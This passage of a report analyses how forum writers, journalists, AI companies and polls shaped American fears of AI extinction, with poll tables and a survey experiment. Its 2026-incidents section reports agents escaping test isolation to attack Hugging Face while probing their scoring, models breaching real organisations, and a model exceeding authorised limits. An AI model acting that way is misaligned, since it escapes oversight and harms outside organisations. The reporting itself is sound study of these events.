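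*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) classified news by type of risk and compared six regions. Emphasis on existential threats was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at only about 9%. Risks to society, such as lost jobs, dominated. In Sweden, according to *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), arguments about short-term risks grew most after ChatGPT, while arguments about long-term risks grew modestly. One argument about long-term risks was that the leading companies were playing Russian roulette. Most articles did not centre on an argument about risk.

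*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that right-leaning American outlets wrote most about criminals and other people misusing AI, while left-leaning ones wrote most about its effects on the economy, society and the environment. The main fear on the forums is different from both, that an AI will act on its own against everyone's wishes.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* has the biggest collection of articles, covering 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts. The researchers used software to group words that appear in similar contexts. Among the groups they chose to publish, the one they labelled existential risk came from Twitter and included words such as "wipe out" and "singularity". The closest newspaper group mixed "doomsday" with campaigns against autonomous weapons. Newspapers wrote relatively more about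 things like smart speakers. The published chart of how topics rose and fell uses only the tweets, so it doesn't show which fears grew in newspapers.

The researchers also interviewed AI professionals, most of them in business, in 2021 and 2023. One software engineer said in 2023 that he completely stopped paying attention when he heard words like "catastrophic".

Ryazanov and colleagues found that statements and references to leaders took up more of the coverage after ChatGPT, and concluded that experts, executives and politicians had become more prominent. One study they reviewed found that ten scholars received 70% of the attention that American and British news gave to AI researchers over thirty years, and that women made up 6% of the experts. Another found that one journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of 3,098 articles from four outlets. Metz also broke the story of Hinton's departure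 from Google, and in 2021 he wrote a long article about Slate Star Codex and its readers in Silicon Valley.

When so few people write and comment on a subject, a small community with good contacts can have a large effect on it. The size of that effect is unknown, because nobody seems to have counted how often reporters quoted people from the forums.

### Books, podcasts and video

After 2023, forum writers increasingly addressed the public directly. In April 2025 a team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a LessWrong member who had resigned from OpenAI, published *AI 2027*, the scenario that Alexander and Lightcone had helped with. The New York Times wrote about it, and within weeks Vice President JD Vance told one of the newspaper's columnists that he had read it. This may be the shortest documented path from the forums to the top of a government, though Vance's having read the scenario doesn't mean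 he believed it.

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a New York Times bestseller. Its bestseller status was only partly evidence of public demand. Soares had announced the book four months earlier on LessWrong, a good place to find loyal readers, and asked them to preorder it. Preorders help a book onto the lists, and a few thousand people buying in the same week can make a bestseller.

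The following month the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it would be safe and the public supported it. More than 100,000 people signed. The organisers still came from the same small network, but the signatories now included people with no obvious connection to LessWrong, such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

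Podcasts suited the argument because a guest could explain it for three hours. Yudkowsky appeared on a cryptocurrency show, *Bankless*, in February 2023, a month before his TIME article, and Joe Rogan interviewed Roman Yampolskiy in July 2025. Rogan could reach far more people than LessWrong. In the *Digital News Report 2025*, 22% of Americans surveyed said they had come across him discussing or commenting on the news in one week of January 2025, while LessWrong had about 4.2 million users worldwide in all of 2025. But the survey figure covers everything Rogan talked about, and nobody knows how many of his listeners heard the episode on AI.

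80,000 Hours, a careers charity from the effective altruism movement, made a film about *AI 2027* that drew millions of views on YouTube. A view may last only a few seconds, and one person can account for several. The figures show that the argument was available to many more people than the forums reached, but they are little evidence of how it affected viewers.

Newsletters have smaller audiences, but some of their readers are journalists and officials. Zvi Mowshowitz, a long-standing member of the rationalist community, publishes a very long weekly review of AI news and cross-posts it to LessWrong. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes *Import AI*. A reporter who subscribes to both may pick up the community's view of which events matter without visiting a forum, and the finished article would not show where that view came from.

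### The summer and autumn of 2026

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Reporters also had a more concrete event to cover that month. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The test involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files. AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026) reported that nearly 700 agents joined the attack.

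At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The forums didn't cause these events, but two organisations from the AI safety community, METR and Redwood Research, helped explain the attack on Hugging Face by publishing investigations on the same day that OpenAI published its own. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, began inside a research centre that Christiano had founded, and Redwood's staff often write for the Alignment Forum. The community had spent two decades preparing to study machines that escape their makers' control, so reporters had few other independent experts to consult.

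METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test would score them. That is much less sinister than a plot against humanity, but it resembles what forum writers had long predicted, that a system would pursue an ordinary goal by means nobody wanted.

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that he had left before his shares vested. Anthropic has roots in the community. Tallinn led its first large round of investment in 2021, and Karnofsky, who had severely criticised Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, joined Anthropic in 2025.

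On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, the industry coordinate how fast it advanced, and governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the proposal on evaluators. Altman promised the same and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. President Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

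When Katja Grace argued for slowing AI down in 2022, she had to persuade other people who already feared it. Less than four years later the heads of rival companies were discussing the idea in public, and on 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council. Her post deserves little of the credit for this. By then the companies had incidents to explain, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several of them. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, which had no legal force. In early October the New York City Council questioned witnesses from the laboratories and people who had recently left them.

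### Who pays for journalism about AI

Some donors who pay for AI safety research also pay for reporting. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which began as a fellowship in 2022, trains reporters and helps pay for their jobs at established outlets, including TIME. It also publishes the news site Transformer. Its backers have included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute.

Vox has covered AI risk since 2018 in Future Perfect, a section inspired by effective altruism. In 2022 the section accepted a grant from Sam Bankman-Fried's family foundation for a reporting project, then paused the project after his company FTX collapsed. The section has also disclosed support from a foundation whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic.

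Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that journalists have missed how two communities, the rationalists and effective altruists, shape the discussion of AI risk, and that coverage should make this influence plain. By mid-2023, when TIME put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover, readers had seen many doomsday scenarios but had seldom learned where they came from. The call for disclosure is fair, because a reader who sees a nonprofit, a professor and a newsletter agree would want to know if one foundation supports all three.

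Critics of the funders also worry that donors can influence coverage without seeing any articles, because paying for ten reporters to cover AI safety and none to cover AI in hospitals changes what the public reads. Tarbell and Vox reply that donors have no say in what their journalists write. Editors at the host newsroom decide what to print, and they could reject a poorly supported story. These safeguards address interference in individual stories better than they address donors' influence over which subjects get covered.

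AI companies and publishers also have money at stake in the coverage, as do donors who fear AI. OpenAI has paid several publishers, including Vox's parent company, to use their articles, while the New York Times has been suing OpenAI since 2023. No one seems to have compared stories by donor-funded reporters with those by their colleagues on the same desk, which would help show whether the funding affects coverage.

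### Is talk of extinction a form of marketing?

Many critics suspect that AI companies encourage talk of extinction because it helps them. Bristow and colleagues list the possible benefits but don't measure them. A product that might destroy the world sounds powerful, which impresses customers and investors. Working on it sounds important, which helps with recruitment. Executives who warn of a disaster get invited to advise on the law, where they can ask for rules that small competitors can't afford, or steer attention away from copyright, privacy and low pay. Media companies gain too, because frightening stories attract readers.

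In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, saying that people might misuse it, and newspapers wrote about an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI released it nine months later. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. The next month TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI law while Altman was calling for regulation around the world.

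Licences can favour big companies. If complying with one cost $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half.

Warnings about AI have also attracted people who want to build it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* cites a 2023 post in which Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. DeepMind's founders had met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. In this account, investors take up the claim that superintelligence is coming but not the call to regulate it, and this can happen without any company planning it.

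People on mailing lists were arguing about AI risk before any of these companies existed, so the companies can't have invented the fear. Altman also published his blog post about the threat to humanity before he had an AI company to promote. Emails made public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that its founders worried privately, between 2015 and 2017, about what would happen if Google or a single person controlled a superhuman AI. People don't usually keep up a sales pitch in private emails to their partners, though they may flatter themselves. Hinton gave up a job at Google to speak out, and Coxon seems to have given up shares.

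AI companies' ordinary publicity is optimistic, and talk of extinction comes mostly from a few chief executives on special occasions. This suggests that the companies don't use extinction to sell their products, since their spokespeople would then be expected to sound gloomy in the news. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) studied AI stories in three leading American newspapers and found that coverage was generally cautious, but more positive when only developers or vendors talked about their own tools. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* likewise describes reporting that industry sources tend to lead, with largely positive assessments and a focus on economics. OpenAI's first Super Bowl advertisement, in 2025, placed ChatGPT in a line of great inventions that began with fire.

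Companies' positions on regulation are the best test of whether their warnings about AI are sincere, because complying with laws costs money. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to guard against catastrophes. It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so start-ups would have been spared. The bill would not have helped a large company crush small rivals, but a company that sincerely feared catastrophe had good reason to consider it. OpenAI opposed it, saying that the federal government should handle the matter. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it.

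OpenAI's behaviour here doesn't fit the charge of regulatory capture very well, but it doesn't reflect well on the company either. Its president later helped fund a political group with more than $100 million that opposes candidates who want strict AI laws. Anthropic endorsed a weaker Californian law in 2025 and gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Leaders of both companies had signed the same sentence about extinction, so signing it was a poor guide to how either company would respond to proposed laws.

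In 2026, talking about danger began to have more serious consequences for AI companies. OpenAI paused the training of its latest models in September and shelved the release of one that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Delaying a product lets competitors get ahead, so it would be a poor way to advertise it. However, the pause followed incidents that were already under investigation, which gave OpenAI legal reasons to be careful. Investors weren't put off. The day after news of the shelved model, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. In February, seven months before Amodei's essay, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

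The strongest version of the marketing charge, that companies made up the danger, is false. It is much more plausible that some executives believe the warnings, benefit from repeating them, and oppose the laws that would follow if everyone else believed them too. Critics often add that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms, but Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested and rejected that claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

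## What opinion polls show

Between mid-September and mid-October 2026, pollsters published at least seven national polls of Americans' views on AI. The share of adults who seemed to fear that AI could wipe out humanity was 33%, 63% or 73% depending on the poll, mostly because the polls asked different questions.

The London firm Public First began a poll for Politico the day after Amodei called for AI companies to pace themselves. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the main results. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters and Ipsos poll from the same week. The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, then polled people about the pace of AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a later poll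 by ABC News and the Washington Post, which included a question on extinction.

| Poll | Interviews (2026) | Adults | Question, in short | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | Should the US speed up, slow down or stop AI? | Slow down; very few said stop |
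| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| AP-NORC | Published by 8 October | — | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |
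| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | How high is the risk that the growth of AI leads to human extinction? | 33% high |

### Why the answers differ

The same public could easily produce both Quinnipiac's 73% and ABC's 33%. Quinnipiac's figure includes everyone who was "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen, while ABC's includes only people who thought the risk was high.

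The polls' results are much closer if we count only the strongest answers. In September, 38% told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned, and 37% told Public First that the risk was significant or that destruction was almost certain. In October, 33% told ABC's pollsters that the risk of extinction was high. When The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, according to Jain. So between a quarter and two-fifths of Americans seem to hold a strong version of the worry. Another quarter to a third choose a milder version when a pollster offers one.

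People can also be very concerned about something they think is unlikely. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction could reasonably be very concerned, since few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. But they wouldn't call extinction likely, and they might not call the risk high. They would count as worried in Quinnipiac's poll but unworried in The Argument's. The median AI researcher, who gave a probability of 10%, would be almost as hard to classify.

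Some people may also answer from their general feeling about AI. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked how concerned people were about AI, without mentioning a specific danger, and 38% said "very". Six months later, 38% were very concerned about AI and human survival. The two groups may not be the same people, but a respondent who dislikes AI can say "very concerned" to either question without having thought about extinction.

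Answers to poll questions about slowing AI down depend heavily on the options offered. Public First asked respondents to choose between two. 48% said that AI was "good enough" and development should pause to reduce risks, while 31% said it should continue because of the benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. People who wanted slower progress without a halt could say so in Quinnipiac's poll, but in Public First's they had to choose between pausing and continuing. A campaigner for a pause could therefore quote the 48%, and an opponent could quote CBS's finding that very few people wanted to stop AI completely.

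Many Americans evidently want the US to develop AI both safely and ahead of other countries, but they choose safety when a pollster makes them choose. Most people in the CBS News poll thought the US had to develop AI faster than China. In the Reuters poll, however, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% thought the opposite. Quinnipiac found a wider gap, 81% to 14%, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

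Poll results also depend on how many people avoid the question. In the Reuters poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, 11% thought it was having a positive one, and the other half gave neither answer. Three weeks later, 57% told ABC's pollsters that AI was bad for society and 42% that it was good. The share of optimists is very unlikely to have almost quadrupled in three weeks. If nobody changed their mind, about 31 points of the undecided half chose "good" and 18 points chose "bad" when they had little room to avoid choosing.

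This makes it risky to infer a trend from different polls. In April 2026, 44% of Americans told Public First that AI was developing too quickly, according to Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026). By October, 64% told AP-NORC "too fast". The summer's incidents may have caused part of the difference. But AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost nobody in that poll was undecided. If a fifth of Public First's respondents had been unsure, leaving them out would have raised the 44% to 55% without anyone becoming more worried.

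Lists of dangers give another picture. Narrative Strategies, a consultancy, let 1,033 registered voters tick every concern they had about AI. Humans losing control of powerful AI systems got 46%, level with children using AI in unsafe ways and behind misinformation and scams, at 59%. Quinnipiac made people choose between two dangers, and 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, compared with 33% who were more concerned about autonomous agents. ABC's respondents rated each risk separately:

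| Possible result of the growth of AI | Share who saw a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Campaign groups sometimes write poll questions that suggest a worry to respondents. In September 2025, interviewers asked whether AI could soon be "used in ways that are dangerous", and gave weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports that 63% said yes and 17% said no. The question introduced the connection between AI and nuclear weapons to respondents who had never made it themselves. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant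 harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who fully expects proper safeguards could agree with that without being worried.

### How much a three-point change means

Reuters reported that the share of Americans who saw AI as having a negative impact on society had risen from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since pollsters began asking the question in March. Each poll reached different people, so a change this small could be due to chance.

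Suppose Ipsos interviewed 1,277 people both times and picked them completely at random. The 95% margin of error on the change would be:

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points

The real change could therefore range from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. Rounding adds some more uncertainty, since 36% and 39% could have been anywhere from 2 to 4 points apart before rounding.

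The Reuters story on the September poll doesn't give the August sample size. The margin of error on the change between the two polls would be 4 points if Ipsos interviewed 1,000 people in August, and 3 points if it interviewed 4,500. Even if Ipsos had interviewed the whole country in August, the margin would still be 2.7 points because of the size of September's sample. Bringing the margin down to 3 points with equal samples would take about 2,000 people in each poll, and detecting a three-point change reliably would take more.

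Real polls are less precise than this, because pollsters have to give some respondents extra weight to make up for the people who didn't answer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which surveyed about 1,320 adults in June and July, published a margin of 3.5 points for a single result. Completely random sampling would have given 2.7. But 1,241 of those adults had also taken part in its previous survey, which makes changes in opinion easier to measure. Someone who is always pessimistic about technology will be pessimistic in both surveys, so he doesn't affect the measured change. In a fresh sample, a few extra pessimists can look like a change in public opinion.

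"The highest since March" is also weaker evidence of a rise than it sounds. If Ipsos had asked the question once a month from March to September and opinion had never changed, the September poll would still have had a one in seven chance of giving the highest result.

### The longest trend

The best long record comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked the same question since before ChatGPT existed. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in the summer of 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in June 2025.

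Nearly all of the rise therefore took place within about eight months. Tech Brew (2025) links it to ChatGPT, which made AI impossible to avoid in the news. But ChatGPT had already been out for two weeks when Pew did its December 2022 survey, and concern had hardly moved, so the release alone evidently didn't alarm people at once. The following months also brought GPT-4, the open letter calling for a six-month halt, Hinton's departure from Google and the 22-word statement on extinction, while millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time. With one survey before all this and one after, it's impossible to tell from the trend which of these developments mattered.

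Between the summers of 2023 and 2025, the share of Americans who were mainly concerned about AI didn't grow, even though AI became much more capable and AI safety organisations put far more effort into reaching the public. The poll question is about daily life, so it could miss a growing fear of extinction among people who still like using chatbots.

Pollsters haven't asked the same question about extinction for nearly as long. In August 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, found that 76% of voters thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports 75% for Democrats and 78% for Republicans. Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026 was for a different question, so the two polls can't show that opinion stayed the same, but agreement was already widespread in 2023.

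Strong concern may have grown more. In spring 2023, 18% of Americans told YouGov they were very concerned about AI ending the human race. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 38% were very concerned. Part of the gap may come from Quinnipiac's milder wording, "potentially threaten human survival", and from its use of phone interviews, while YouGov polls online. But these differences probably don't explain the full 20 points.

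By international standards, Americans are unusually worried about AI. When Pew asked its question in 25 countries in 2025, 34% of people in the typical country were more concerned than excited, compared with 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea. The US and Australia were near the top, but so were Italy, Brazil and Greece. We might expect English-speaking countries to stand out more if English-language forums had directly caused much of this concern. This is a rough test, since countries differ in many other ways and the question isn't about extinction.

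### Concern and priority

In The Argument's survey, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain adds that 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and made AI a priority, or roughly 7% of those who expected it. About 4% of voters made AI a priority without expecting extinction, or roughly 5% of the remaining 73%. Voters who believed AI would probably end humanity were therefore only slightly more likely to treat it as a top issue. Some may have thought nothing could be done. Others may have meant a very distant future, or ticked "likely" without much thought.

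Chapman University in California surveys Americans about their fears each year, and in April 2026 AI entered the top ten for the first time. According to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a report from Greece, 51.9% of the 1,221 respondents were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics, which ranked third behind corrupt officials and a new world war. But 2026 was the first year the survey included specific questions about AI, so these fears couldn't have made the list before.

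Respondents also rated AI's effect on politics as more worrying than the serious illness of a loved one, by a tenth of a point. Probably few people worry about AI in politics as often as they worry about a sick parent. The survey measured how respondents felt about each item on a list after reading it, not how often they worried about it.

Data centre construction was the AI issue with the most obvious political weight in the 2026 midterm elections. Two-thirds of ABC's respondents opposed new data centres in the US, and 72% opposed one in their own community. When Quinnipiac asked opponents in March for their reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons, so nobody could choose fear of AI itself. But people who think AI is perfectly safe could still object to a data centre because of higher bills.

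Concern about AI is also unlikely to affect people's votes if they see no difference between the parties on the issue. Nearly half of ABC's respondents trusted neither party to handle AI, and in the AP-NORC poll only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to deal with it. A junior-high teacher in Utah told the AP that the president was letting AI companies do whatever they wanted, but she didn't expect the Democrats to do better.

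After the election, Sacred Heart University surveyed voters in Connecticut, where it is based, New York and New Jersey. WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026) reports that more than seven in ten were concerned about misleading political content made with AI, and more than half believed they had come across political content made partly with AI during the campaign. Again, the pollsters raised the subject, and they asked about fake pictures and videos, which are very different from the forums' main fear.

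### Party, age and experience

Americans of both parties worry about AI, but Democrats are now more likely to worry a lot. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) called AI a relatively nonpartisan issue because almost identical shares of each party in its survey saw it as at least somewhat risky for society. The party gap appears when we count only stronger answers, as in a September poll for The Economist described in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

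| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society (Wisconsin) | 85% | 84% |
| At least somewhat concerned about AI (Quinnipiac, March) | 89% | 78% |
| Very concerned about AI (Quinnipiac, March) | 49% | 28% |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% |
| High risk of human extinction (ABC, October) | 40% | 24% |

In Politico's poll, people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and those who voted for Trump were equally likely to think it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, as Landymore (2026) points out in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The two groups differed in the middle of the scale, and overall 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. They disagreed more about what to do, with 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters in favour of a pause.

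In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 percentage points more likely than Democrats to tell the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025 the two parties were level, according to Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. The Republican figure had fallen by nine points since 2023, while the Democratic figure had risen.

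Party loyalty is the most likely reason. Trump returned to office in January 2025 as a supporter of rapid AI development, and later called warnings about AI a "hoax". The forums' arguments hadn't changed in a way that would frighten Democrats while reassuring Republicans. But Trump's influence has limits, since 54% of Republicans still thought in October 2026 that the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI.

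Young people are more negative about AI than older people on some questions, but not all. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over, and AP-NORC also found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60. But in Quinnipiac's March poll, between 35% and 39% of every generation born after 1945 said they were "very" concerned about AI in general. The generations differed much more about work, with 81% of the youngest adults expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 57% of those born before 1946.

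Views of AI also vary with income. In a Quinnipiac University poll (2025), people with lower incomes tended to see AI as a threat, while those with higher incomes tended to see it as a benefit. In March 2026, 16% of people in households earning more than $200,000 were very excited about AI, compared with 4% of those in households earning less than $50,000.

People who say they know a lot about AI seem to have stronger feelings about it, both positive and negative. Half of those who told Quinnipiac that they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned and 12% were very excited, compared with 31% and 3% of those who said they knew hardly anything. As with the AI researchers who knew the forums' vocabulary, some may have learned about AI because they were already worried.

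People who use AI regularly seem slightly less afraid of it. In the Chapman survey, 46% of people who used AI at least once a week were afraid that it would harm politics, compared with 55% of people who never used it. This may be because frightened people avoid AI, or because regular users find it less frightening than they expected.

### Testing the causes against the dates

Polls from before July were not much more favorable to AI than later ones, which suggests that the summer's incidents did not turn Americans against it. In late February and early March, 57% of voters told NBC News that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and 34% said the reverse (The Washington Times, 2026). In April, voters told Fox News that AI did more harm than good to privacy, by 63% to 13%, and to job creation, by 56% to 21% (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

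Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. This is the most useful poll question for dating the change in opinion.

| Date | More harm | More good | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

The 11-point rise came before the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and the call to pace the frontier. After these events, the figure was 2 points lower. The margin of error on that drop is about 5 points, so the share could have risen by as much as 3, but a large increase is very unlikely. Much of the earlier rise seems to have come from people making up their minds. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the undecided share fell by 7 points and the share who expected more good fell by 4.

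YouGov recorded a smaller change in the same direction. In August 2025, 32% of Americans expected AI to have positive effects on society, according to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By January 2026, only 26% did, according to YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026). The 6-point drop is only just larger than the margin of error, but it makes it more likely that opinion was getting worse before the best-known incidents of 2026.

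Job fears fit these dates better. Between Quinnipiac's polls of April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of employed Americans who worried that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. These fears rose together with the wider pessimism, and the incidents came later. This doesn't prove that job fears caused the pessimism, since both could come from a growing dislike of AI.

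Personal use rose over the same period. The share of Americans who had used AI to research a subject they were curious about went from 37% to 51%, and the share who said they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. In the Chapman survey, regular users were less afraid of AI than people who never use it, which suggests that using AI is not the main cause of negative views of it.

A question about day-to-day life may be a bad way to detect the effect of rogue agents, though. Someone could read about the attack on Hugging Face, start to worry about human survival, and still expect AI to help with her emails. Quinnipiac didn't ask about human survival in March, so its polls can't show whether that worry grew over the summer. YouGov described concern as rising quickly in September, which suggests views of AI's dangers may have changed more than views of its everyday effects.

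The company leaders' warnings reached many people. In the Reuters poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. People tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but even half that share would be a large audience. About half of Politico's respondents thought the AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Public First asked its question about the destruction of humanity only after the warnings, so it is unknown how many of the 63% would have given the same answer a month earlier.

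Films such as *The Terminator*, which came out in 1984, are too old to explain why Americans became more concerned about AI in 2023. But they may help explain why so many people had an answer ready the first time a pollster asked them about extinction. Most of them had already seen machines try to exterminate humanity on screen, and didn't need LessWrong to imagine it. A truck driver in Minnesota told the AP that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *The Terminator*, saying "People relate to that."

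### Do any polls measure exposure to the forums?

None of these polls seems to have asked whether people had read LessWrong, the EA Forum or any similar site. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked how much people had heard, read or seen about AI, which covers everything from a technical essay to a phone advertisement. Reuters asked about one piece of news.

Adding a question about LessWrong to an ordinary poll wouldn't help much. The site had roughly 4.2 million users in 2025. If half were American adults, which is probably a generous estimate, they would make up about 0.8% of the adult population, or about 16 respondents in a poll the size of Politico's. Even if all these users were worried only because of the forum, they would account for less than one percentage point of Quinnipiac's 73%.

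To trace an influence that passed through journalists, company leaders, podcasts, books or friends, pollsters would have to ask worried people what first made them worry and whose warnings they remember. They would then have to find out where the people who gave those warnings got the idea. Many respondents wouldn't remember. If someone heard the argument from a colleague, who heard it from Joe Rogan, who heard it from Roman Yampolskiy, she would probably mention only the colleague.

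## What experiments show about messages and discussion

Experimenters can choose at random who reads a warning and then compare readers with non-readers, so they don't need people to remember what first worried them.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics have long complained that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in 2024 with three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

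One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the style would be the same for every group.

Participants then rated statements about catastrophes, present harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the answers. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance. With that many tests, three or four would usually look like real effects by chance, so the p-values are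 adjusted for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause a catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI could cause a catastrophe | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI could cause a catastrophe | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI could cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
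| AI could cause present harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI could cause present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

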